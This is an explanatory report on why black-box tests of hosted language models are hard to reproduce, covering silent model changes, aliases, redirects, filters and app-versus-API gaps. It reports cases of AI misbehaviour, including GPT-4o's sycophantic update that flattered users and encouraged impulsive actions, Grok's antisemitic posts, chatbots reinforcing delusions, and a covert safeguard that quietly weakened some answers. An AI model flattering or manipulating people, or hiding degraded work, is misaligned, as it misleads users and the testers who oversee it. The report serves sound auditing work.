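# Reproducibility limits of black-box testing against language models that change without notice

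## What a black-box test of a hosted model can and cannot see

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next fragment is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Most people who use such models never have a copy of them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on their providers' servers, and users reach them through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A hosted model is one that outsiders can reach only in these ways.

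Researchers, auditors and journalists test hosted models by sending them text and studying the replies. These are called black-box tests because the tester sees the inputs and outputs but not the model's internals, the provider's settings or the server logs. The provider can change the service at any time without announcing it or changing its name, so a chatbot that gave bad advice in March may give good advice in June, or the reverse.

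La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Language-Models-as-a-Service* that a provider can replace the model behind a web page without any visible break. Their example was a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI removed from its list on 11 May 2023, which made every experiment on it impossible to repeat. In *TEL'M*, a proposal for more rigorous testing, Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024) gave two reasons why a tester might be unable to reproduce a remote model's answers: randomness in how the model generates text, and continuing adaptation of the platform. Either can produce a different answer to the same question, so the two look alike from outside.

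Black-box access is the weakest kind an auditor can have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) contrasts it with white-box access, which lets auditors inspect the model's inner workings, and with outside-the-box access to documents, data and code from development and deployment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) accepts this ranking but treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because the answers are concrete evidence about the specific system. It also calls black-box results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for a hosted model, because the results show only how the service responded to that tester on the day of the test.

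### The path of one request

When someone asks a chat app for the voter registration deadline for a local election, the question passes through several components before an answer appears. These components differ in number and order between providers, and outsiders have only partial information about them.

The app first adds other text to the question. Most apps begin with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions written by the provider. According to *System prompts*, a page in Anthropic's documentation, the company's Claude apps use this prompt to supply the current date and encourage certain formatting. Anthropic periodically updates the prompt, but the updates do not apply to the API, so the same question can reach the same model with different text around it. Most providers keep their prompts hidden. Anthropic publishes current and past prompts for its consumer apps, though not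 for Claude Code or Cowork, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted. The app may also add earlier messages, stored memories about the user and web search results. A fresh session has no earlier messages, but it may still inherit account settings, memory or routing.

A router may choose which model answers. In September 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said the company was testing a routing system for sensitive and emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system routed each message separately, so it could switch to another model mid-chat and back again. Users could find out which model was active by asking.

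Safety filters, which are often separate classifiers, screen the request, the answer or both. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes checks on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. These checks cover all of the model's input, including memory, files and search results, so text the tester never typed can trigger them. Anthropic says its work on the filters includes factoring in "account trust signals", which suggests that two testers who send identical text may be treated differently. If a filter flags a request, the app may pass it to a less capable model, in which case it shows a notice and labels the answer. The API switches models only if the customer has set it up to. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, it returns a normal response with "refusal" as the stop reason, rather than an error. A test script that checks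 only for errors would log this as an empty answer.

If the request gets through, it arrives at the model proper. The model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training produced and that determine how it turns input into output. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the weights yield a score for every token that could come next. Sampling turns the scores into a choice. In the usual scheme, token *i* with score *z*ᵢ has probability

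*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters. Say only two tokens are in the running, one leading to the right deadline with a score of 2 and one leading to a wrong deadline with a score of 1. At *T* = 1 the right one has a probability of 0.73. At *T* = 0.5 it has 0.88, and as *T* approaches zero its probability approaches 1. At *T* = 1, then, the same weights and the same text would produce the wrong deadline about 27 times in 100.

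Testers have less control over sampling than they once had. In an API reference from early 2025, Anthropic let users set the temperature anywhere from 0 to 1 and warned that even 0 would not make results fully deterministic. According to Anthropic's 2026 release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default. Some models also generate reasoning before the answer. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, developers cannot switch this off for those two models, and the API provides a summary of the reasoning.

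The serving configuration is everything on the provider's side except the weights: hardware, software, routing, filters, system prompt and defaults. A tester's view of the path from request to response depends on how they access the model.

| Step | Through an app | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's text | Visible | Visible |
| System prompt | Usually hidden | The tester can usually write one |
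| Memory, files, search results | Partly visible | Mostly under the tester's control |
| Router | Hidden, apart from an occasional label | Hidden, apart from a model name in the response |
| Safety filters | Visible only through refusals and notices | Visible only through refusals, sometimes with a category |
| Weights | Hidden | Hidden |
| Token sampling | Hidden | Hidden, with a few adjustable settings on some models |
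| The answer | Visible | Visible |

The model name in an API response is the served-model string. It can reveal that the provider substituted another model, but the provider supplies this label and the tester cannot check it independently.

### What a model's name covers

A user requests a model by its identifier, which may be a snapshot, meant to keep referring to the same fixed version, or an alias, which the provider may point at a newer model. According to Anthropic's *Models overview* in September 2025, aliases usually moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

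A tester can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the undated name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6, also undated, is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single undated name as both the model's identifier and its default snapshot.

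Even a true snapshot may not fix everything that affects a hosted model's output. Anthropic promises constant weights for each identifier but reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them, and it acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI has gone further, promising not to make changes to a pinned model that affect its outputs. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has yet shown how far that promise holds. A silent change is a change to the weights or serving configuration that neither the identifier nor the response reveals. Providers have documented several such changes after they happened.

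Conversely, two model names can refer to the same weights. Anthropic states in a published system prompt that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but that Fable 5 has additional safety measures. A refusal by Fable 5 is therefore weak evidence of how Mythos 5 would respond.

### Three ways to repeat a test

A tester who gets a surprising answer can repeat the question immediately. If the model identifier, account and settings stay the same, differences among the answers come mostly from chance, although a router or gradual rollout can send requests to different versions of the service within the same hour. In a re-test, which repeats an earlier test at a later date with the same inputs and procedure, differences can come from both chance and any changes the provider has made since. An independent team's results may also differ because it uses its own accounts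 and software and may interpret the written procedure differently.

The standard vocabulary fits these cases poorly. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from ACM, the main professional society for computing, uses "repeatability" for researchers repeating their own result, "reproducibility" for an independent group getting the same result with the original authors' materials, and "replicability" for a group getting it with materials it built itself. (ACM swapped the last two terms in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, so older papers may use them the other way round.) ACM's full definition of reproducibility also requires the same measuring system and the same operating conditions, and an outside team testing a hosted model cannot confirm that it has either.

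Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce 18 software engineering studies from 2024 that used OpenAI models and appeared to come with usable code and data. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced. Two seemed partly reproducible and three did not. The other 13 failed because of poor record-keeping, so their failures shouldn't be attributed to changing models. Waiting to reproduce a study adds another risk, because providers retire old models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) warns that peer review and publication alone may take up much of a commercial model's supported life. Some findings will therefore be published with little time left to check them.

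### Why a downloaded model avoids most of this

Some developers publish their models' weights. A tester who downloads them can keep a copy, write the system prompt, leave out the router and the filters, and record the version of every piece of software involved. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, stress two benefits. First, the file on the tester's disk does not change, and the tester can run the model separately from the product that normally surrounds it. Second, the tester can see the full set of probabilities behind each token. In the example above, the tester would see the 0.73 and the 0.27 directly, while a black-box tester has to estimate them by sending the same prompt many times.

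Differences in hardware, software versions and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory) can still alter the output, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to report them. Large models also need expensive machines. Renting time on a company's servers to run an open model is cheaper, and Michaelov and colleagues think this resolves the versioning problem. That seems right for the weights if the company serves the version it names, but researchers again lose control of the hardware and software.

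Someone who wants to know what ChatGPT tells voters has to test ChatGPT, because testing a downloaded model doesn't show how the product itself behaves. Michaelov and colleagues accept this, and count research on possible harms among the cases where testing a closed commercial system is appropriate.

### Four kinds of claim

How much the hidden steps matter depends on what the tester wants to claim. Suppose that on 4 March a journalist asks a chatbot for one town's voter registration deadline in ten fresh sessions and saves every transcript. Seven answers are right and three are wrong.

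"The chatbot gave a wrong deadline" is an existence claim, which is true if the behaviour occurred at least once under recorded conditions. One of the three transcripts is enough to support it, together with the date, the exact question, the identifier or product name, the known settings and the official deadline for comparison. No later update can make the claim false. Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models fully adequate for this kind of finding and for little else.

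"The chatbot gives a wrong deadline 30 percent of the time" is a rate claim, meaning a claim about how often a behaviour occurs under stated conditions. Ten sessions barely support such a claim, because 3 wrong answers out of 10 give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent by the standard exact method. With 300 wrong answers in 1,000 sessions, the interval narrows to roughly 27 to 33 percent. Both intervals assume that the sessions were independent and that the service stayed the same throughout. A larger sample takes longer to collect, which gives the provider more time to change something partway through. The rate also applies only to that wording of the question and that kind of account, and it might be quite different for another town.

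"The chatbot is wrong because its training data is out of date" is a cause claim, meaning it attributes the behaviour to a particular component or change. A thousand more sessions of the same sort would not show whether it is true. The weights may favour an old deadline, but a web search may instead have returned last year's page, or the router may have sent three of the ten questions to a weaker model. The three bad sessions may also have differed from the seven good ones only in the random draw of tokens. To choose between these explanations, the journalist would need to change one component while keeping the others fixed, but an outside tester cannot control most of them. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem and see no reliable way around it for a model inside a closed product.

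In an article published in June, "The chatbot still gives voters the wrong deadline" means that the current service can still produce the error. That claim needs a new test, however many transcripts were collected in March. A single wrong answer in June shows that the fault can still occur, but ten right answers are much weaker evidence that it has been fixed. If the true error rate were still 30 percent, ten right answers in a row would occur only about 3 percent of the time, so such a run looks like good evidence of a repair. But the March results were also compatible with an error rate of 7 percent, and at that rate an unchanged service would give ten right answers in a row nearly half the time.

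## How a model changes while its name stays the same

A tester who repeats a March question in June will usually request the model by the same name, but the provider may since have pointed that name at a different model, altered the weights, or changed the surrounding prompts, filters, settings or machines. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of how long fairness audits of language models stay valid, calls it product drift when the provider replaces or removes the model behind an identifier, and version drift when the provider serves the same model differently. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened. Facchini found that one OpenAI snapshot behaved differently after a year but could not say why.

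### Aliases that move

Some model names are designed to refer to different models over time. Google offers developers an alias, gemini-flash-latest, for the newest model in its cheaper Flash line. According to Google's release notes, the company pointed this alias at Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. A tester who sent the same prompts to gemini-flash-latest in March and in June would have tested two different models.

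The word "latest" in a model's name indicates that the model may change. OpenAI's chat-latest gives developers the newest model available in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four updates to it between 24 June and 24 November 2026. The entries confusingly call it a "snapshot", although recent ones add that OpenAI will update it regularly. Other aliases look like ordinary model names. When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, it made gpt-5.6 an alias for one member of the family, gpt-5.6-sol.

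After a provider points an alias to a different model version, the tester's requests still work, but the answers may differ in content, length or style. Testers who save the model identifier returned with each response may notice the change, but an app may show only the product name.

### Retired names that still work

When some providers retire a model, they keep its name working and send its requests to a newer model. If those requests failed instead, it would be inconvenient, but testers would know the old model was gone.

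On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated gemini-3.7-flash and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. It had released the older model for general use only eight weeks earlier, and Google's release notes contain no advance warning of the redirect. An earlier redirect that year was more misleading. On 26 February, Google announced that it would shut down gemini-3-pro-preview on 9 March. On 9 March, it reported that the model had been shut down and that the name "now points to" Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Someone who had read only the February notice and still got answers in mid-March could reasonably have thought that Google had postponed the shutdown.

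xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, redirected a whole group of names at once. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* lists eight retired models, seven of which produce text. Requests for six of those seven now go to Grok 4.3, and requests for the coding model grok-code-fast-1 go to a newer coding model. xAI also sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. It is "low" for requests that name an old reasoning model and "none" for requests that name an old non-reasoning model.

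Suppose a tester measured how often grok-4-0709 invented legal citations, then repeated the test under the same name in June. By then the name might refer to a different model, Grok 4.3, running at a different reasoning effort. A higher error rate would not show that Grok 4.3 was worse than its predecessor, because it might do better at a higher reasoning effort.

xAI tells customers that they don't need to change their code to avoid breakage. For a business running a customer service bot, that is helpful. For a tester, an error message would have been better. The invoice may offer a clue, since xAI charges Grok 4.3 prices for redirected requests.

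Facchini says providers disclose such redirects only on changelogs and deprecation pages, not in the model's response. That may be right, but Facchini's October tests requested gemini-3.8-flash by its own name, so they did not cover redirected responses. Testers should still save the model name returned with each response.

Retirement dates also depend on who hosts the model. In *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* (2026), published on 8 May, GitHub announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop that model a week later. It had brought the date forward because the model's provider was retiring it. According to Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*, Oracle's cloud service kept Grok 4 until 15 August, three months after xAI began redirecting the name on its own API. A tester might have used those three months to repeat an old Grok 4 test. But Oracle hosts some models itself and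 passes requests for others to outside servers, so the tester would first have needed to find out which applied to Grok 4.

A model can also remain available to only some people. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to users who had actively used them before, to preserve capacity. An independent team that had never used Gemini 2.5 therefore could not repeat a test that the original team could still run.

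### New weights under an old name

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the weights of GPT-4o in ChatGPT and then put the old ones back, all within a week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough dates to reconstruct what users were getting:

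| Date in 2025 | What answered as GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version, except for a small group of users in a trial |
| 24–25 April | The earlier version for some users and the new one for others |
| 26–27 April | The new version |
| Late on 27 April | The new version with a revised system prompt |
| 28 April, for about 24 hours | A mixture, as OpenAI restored the earlier version |
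| After the rollback | The earlier version |

The model was called GPT-4o throughout that week. A researcher who spent the week asking ChatGPT about impulsive plans, such as quitting a job without savings, and counting how often it encouraged them would have combined results from at least three configurations. Each transcript would still show that a particular response occurred, but the overall percentage would not describe any version that OpenAI had served.

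Even the rollback may not have restored the service exactly. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was also refining its system prompts to discourage sycophancy, so the old weights may have come back with different instructions.

By OpenAI's own count, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. The April update was unusual because so many users noticed it. They could have missed a smaller change in how often the model gave a wrong date or refused a medical question.

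### Rewritten system prompts

A provider can change a chatbot's behaviour without modifying its weights. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can do this quickly, without a full update. Grok's behaviour changed this way several times that year.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change.

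Two months later, that page proved an incomplete guide. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had updated its public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Anyone following the GitHub page would naturally have blamed that instruction.

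xAI blamed something else. According to its statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally brought old instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours. The company said it had run experiments to find the responsible lines, which Willison (2025) reproduced. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. In a separate post, Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, and that the company was updating the page by hand. A published prompt is useful evidence, but it does not prove what the provider was serving at a given hour.

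The *New York Times* tried to recreate Grok's earlier behaviour by running system prompts xAI had used at different times through the API. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that journalists asked 41 political questions under these prompts. By the 11 July version, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, although Grok still leaned left on topics such as abortion. A version for businesses, without these editorial prompts, gave more neutral answers.

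Testing prompts through the API is a sensible way to compare them, since the tester can change the prompt and keep the rest of the request the same. It is weaker evidence of what users of X saw on a particular day, because the reporters could test only the prompts they had, and the API may have used a different model from the one answering on X at the time. People using Grok on X could not tell from the screen which prompt was in use.

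### Default settings, software and hardware

If a tester doesn't specify an option, the provider's default applies. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI changed the default for compaction in its Agents API, a service for building programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Compaction condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can continue, and it now runs in the background unless the developer chooses otherwise. A test script that didn't mention compaction would therefore have worked differently the next day. OpenAI warned only that the change might use more tokens, but in a long session it could conceivably also affect which details the model can use when it answers.

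Bug fixes can have larger effects. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it announced that it had fixed a fault in their image-encoding software that had made them worse at understanding pictures, but it kept the same model names. A tester who gave GPT-6 Sol a set of charts on 23 September and got poor results had measured the fault as well as the model. OpenAI recommended that anyone working with images rerun their evaluations, but testers who don't read the changelog could miss this recommendation.

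Changes to the machines and their configuration are harder to date. Facchini found a statement from OpenAI that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, and that this can alter the output of the same model. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise not to make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs, unless the promise covers only changes to the model itself. A tester would see slightly different wording, or a different answer to a borderline question, and would not know when the configuration had changed.

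### Filters and fallback models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with two kinds of safeguard. The first worked openly, much like the filters on Opus 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the service could refuse requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, or pass them to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice.

The second applied to requests about developing frontier language models, and users could not see it. Willison (2026) quoted the passage on it from the system card, Anthropic's document on a model's testing and safeguards. Fable 5 would answer such requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective. The passage listed three methods: altering the prompt, using steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning a small number of weights.

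A researcher who asked for help designing a training pipeline could have received a deliberately weakened answer that looked like an ordinary one, and would naturally have concluded that Fable 5 was not very good at the task. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. If every request had that chance of triggering them, 1,000 requests would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one affected answer. But Anthropic expected the affected requests to come mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Most testers would therefore never have encountered the safeguards, while someone testing the model's ability to do AI research might have triggered them repeatedly.

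Critics told Fortune (2026) that the practice undermined the basic expectation that a tool should either do what a user asks or indicate that it won't. The AI policy analyst Dean W. Ball called it "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon backed down, saying on or around 11 June that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal, according to statements collected in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

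This helped testers, but it was also another change under the same name. A tester who asked about training language models might have received a weakened answer from Fable 5 in launch week and an answer from Opus 4.8 the week after. Anthropic changed the filters again on 1 July, when it redeployed Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

### Undisclosed changes and unread pages

A silent change may still be documented. Google and xAI both posted their redirects, with dates, on public pages. A tester who missed them in October or May could look them up later and work out which results came before the change.

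With the Fable 5 safeguards, Anthropic disclosed in the system card that it would weaken some answers, but a user had no way of knowing whether a particular answer was one of them. A tester who read the system card would have had reason to suspect a whole category of results without knowing which ones to discard.

OpenAI gave users much less information at the time when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. It admitted that it had not proactively announced the update and that its release notes had contained too little information. It published its full account on 2 May, a week after the rollout. xAI also explained Grok's July fault only afterwards, and the instructions it blamed were missing from the page it had set up to disclose them.

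Facchini concludes that providers give dates for product drift but not for version drift. This rule of thumb is useful but has exceptions. Facchini's own documents include a date for the new Fable 5 filter, and OpenAI gave one for its image fix. Providers are most likely to leave out dates for routine infrastructure adjustments, which they may not consider worth announcing individually.

These differences affect what a journalist can fairly write. A journalist who has only the saved response can write that it gave no sign that the model had changed. Accusing the company of changing the model without telling anyone requires a search of the release notes, deprecation pages, system cards and help pages available at the time. Those pages can change too. xAI last updated its page about the May 2026 retirements on 2 September, so a reader who opens it now can't assume that customers saw the same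 text in May. A dated copy saved at the time would avoid this problem.

### Notice periods and contracts

Facchini examined the public documentation, policies and terms of use of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, to find out what providers commit to. Facchini sorted 43 passages, all from pages accessed on 29 October 2026, into seven categories, including notice periods, what a model name promises, and contract terms. Only one person did the sorting, with help from a language model, so we don't know whether a second reader would have agreed. Facchini published a table of the passages with their web addresses, so others can check them.

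The stated notice periods for generally available models ranged from none to six months:

| Company | Stated minimum notice | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14: 3 months' notice |
| Mistral | 6 months | mistral-large-2411: 3 months' notice |
| Anthropic | 60 days | claude-fable-5-1: still active |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: removal date documented, but no notice date |
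| Google | None | gemini-2.0-flash: about 3.5 months' notice |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, the provider gave half of what it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for retiring GPT-4.1 early. Two cases are too few to show that providers usually break their promises. OpenAI gave a full six months' notice for several transcription models in August 2026, and according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it gave older image models one day less.

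Google's release notes suggest a third shortfall. Facchini found that Google promises two weeks' notice for preview models, but Google shut down gemini-3-pro-preview only 11 days after its February announcement about the model. Facchini read the policy in October, though, and it may have been different in February.

Even if a provider always gave six months' notice, testers would not have enough time for a study that repeats its measurements after a year. The notice periods also apply to the retirement of a model, not to a new system prompt, a bug fix or a stricter filter.

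The contracts offer less protection than the documentation. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or promised to announce changes to it, and every one reserved the right to change or discontinue the service. Google's terms allow it to discontinue any API at any time without liability. OpenAI's terms let customers terminate if the company materially reduces functionality, but terminating does not restore the old model. Mistral promises "reasonable" notice before it discontinues a service, without specifying a number of days. Anthropic's 60-day commitment is in its documentation, not its commercial terms, so the company could change it by editing a web page. These are standard public terms, and large customers may have negotiated better ones.

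Four of the six companies offer fixed snapshots, but Facchini found that only Anthropic promises without restrictions that the model itself will stay the same. Even that promise does not cover infrastructure, default settings, or the routing and filters already mentioned.

### Why providers change models quickly

Providers often have good reasons to change a model without advance notice. When OpenAI realised that GPT-4o was encouraging impulsive behaviour, it changed the system prompt the same night and began the rollback the next day. Sixty days' notice would have meant two more months of harmful answers. Leaving the image fault in GPT-6 Sol unfixed to give testers consistent results would have made as little sense.

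Cost and capacity also give providers reason to retire or restrict old models, which occupy hardware that could serve newer ones. Google cited capacity when it restricted access to Gemini 2.5, and xAI said it was retiring older models to focus on its newest generation. Facchini adds that competition on price and capability gives providers a constant incentive to replace their models.

Anthropic had a different reason for hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards. In the statement quoted by Willison, it said that people can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Invisible ones could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with few false positives. The argument has some merit, because a notice after every flagged request does help someone find the filter's limits. But Anthropic itself concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off.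 The argument also applies only to notices about individual requests, since publishing the date of a filter change would give an attacker very little information.

None of these reasons prevents a provider from announcing a change when it makes it or shortly afterwards. A dated changelog entry would not have delayed the GPT-4o rollback by an hour, and it would have let testers separate the results they collected before the change from those collected after it. OpenAI accepted this in May 2025, when it promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations.

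Facchini proposes that every response should identify the version that produced it, and that a change of model should trigger a new audit. This would help if the version label also changed whenever the provider altered a prompt or a filter. Facchini's label would include the names of the model requested and the model served, along with a fingerprint, a code meant to identify the version in use. Without something like the fingerprint, a provider could add a new filter without changing the label.

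Better announcements would not remove the need to test again, because providers don't always know what they have changed. OpenAI's own evaluations of the April 2025 update generally looked good, and the users in its small trial seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. If OpenAI had announced the update on 24 April, it would probably have described improvements in how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, but it could not have warned anyone about the sycophancy.

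## Set up the test: interface, session and records

A tester first has to choose between the provider's app and its API. The two can differ in system prompt, filters, tools and default settings even when both show the same model name, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

### The dispute over an election test

In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) put voters' questions to seven AI products. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted them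 might have registered too late.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface and found them comparable.

The objection is reasonable but incomplete. Most voters who use Claude use the app, so an error rate measured through the API describes their experience only if the app makes about as many mistakes. But Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been missing, not that they would have corrected the deadlines.

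IFPG's reply is the right kind of evidence, but its strength depends on how many answers IFPG compared. Suppose it had put 50 questions to each interface and found 17 errors through the API and 12 on the web. The error rates would be 34 and 24 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −8 to 28 percentage points if the answers were independent. Someone could call those results comparable, even though they would be consistent with both no difference and a large one.

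In January 2024, Proof News, a journalism nonprofit, tested five models through their APIs and found many inaccurate answers about voting. Meta and Google responded that their consumer chatbots would better reflect their work on election accuracy. Proof News therefore put six of the questions to four consumer chatbots and reported the results in *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Meta AI and Gemini gave stock answers that referred voters elsewhere. ChatGPT and Claude did better on some questions than in the API test. For example, GPT-4 had said through the API that a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas, while ChatGPT correctly indicated that state law prohibits this.

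More than the interface had changed between the two tests, however. Weeks had passed, the companies had seen the questions, and the free version of ChatGPT ran GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4. The second test showed what those chatbots were telling voters in the app, as the companies had asked, but the reporters could not tell from it how much of the improvement came from switching to the app.

### How far apps and APIs differ

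Answers in the app and through the API can differ because of information in the system prompt. Willison (2026) reproduced a passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about the suspension of two other Claude models in June 2026. The suspension happened after the model's training data ended, and according to the passage, this notice is Claude's only source of information about it. A tester who asked about the suspension through the API, without that prompt or a web search, could easily get a wrong answer that app users would not see.

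Copying the published prompt into an API request doesn't solve this. Anthropic says it publishes one version of its core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It uses other, unpublished versions when web search is on. Web search is probably the more realistic setting for a question about this year's registration deadline.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect of such differences. They sent the same questions from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, through both the API and the web interface. Their software held each question until every session was ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds, so an update was unlikely to affect only one interface.

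On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6 points. The gap varied greatly. On a test of sycophancy, where a higher score is better, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6 through the API and 44.2 in the app. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5 percent) but lower in the app (90.8 to 93.9 percent), so someone choosing between them for a public website could have reached opposite conclusions depending on the interface.

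Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding publicly circulated system prompts, which might have been incomplete or out of date. This made the API's repeated answers about as inconsistent as the app's, but the average size of the accuracy gap shrank only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These figures are larger than 3.4 because they measure the gap regardless of which interface did better, and they cover only five systems. Changing the temperature had no detectable effect on accuracy. The researchers could not confirm that the app and the API used the same weights, so part of the gap may come from different models.

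A tester can't correct for the interface by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the direction of the difference can change from one model to the next. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, submitted 50 patients' questions three times to each version and interface they compared. With GPT-5.3, 98 percent of ChatGPT's answers invited the user to continue the conversation, for example by asking for more details, compared with 71 percent through the API. With GPT-5.4, 67 percent did so in ChatGPT and 99 percent through the API. The medical content differed much less than the style, so results about which conditions the answers mention might carry over between interfaces better than results about how the answers engage the patient.

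In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the API with ChatGPT in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who showed signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, was nearly twice as intense through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5's was more intense in ChatGPT, but by a smaller margin. OpenAI had provided the API models specifically for evaluating ChatGPT's behaviour.

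Testers should choose the interface that matches the claim they want to make. A journalist writing about what Claude tells voters should use the app, on the plan most of those voters have. A software company choosing a model for its own product should use the API with the system prompt it intends to use. If testing in the app would be too slow, the tester can run most questions through the API and a random sample through both the API and the app, then report the two sets separately.

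If companies' models are tested through different interfaces, a ranking of them reflects the interfaces as well as the models. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested five of six chatbots through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models. Meta offered no comparable API, so the researchers typed the questions into Meta AI by hand. They warned that Meta's results were not directly comparable with the others.

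Testing an app at scale also takes longer and may break the provider's terms of use, which can restrict automated browsing. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions in any three-hour period and took eleven weeks to collect their data, long enough for the service to change partway through.

### What a fresh session resets

A new chat starts without the earlier messages, but much else can stay the same:

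| What may affect the answer | Does a new chat clear it? | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages | Yes | Open a new chat for each question |
| Memory of other chats | Not necessarily | Turn memory off or use a temporary chat |
| Custom instructions | Usually not | Leave them blank and save a copy of the settings page |
| Account tier | No | Use the tier that the claim is about |
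| Region | No | Test from the relevant place and record it |
| Experiment group | Usually not | Compare several accounts |
| Caching (reuse of earlier processing) | Not necessarily | Record the time between requests |
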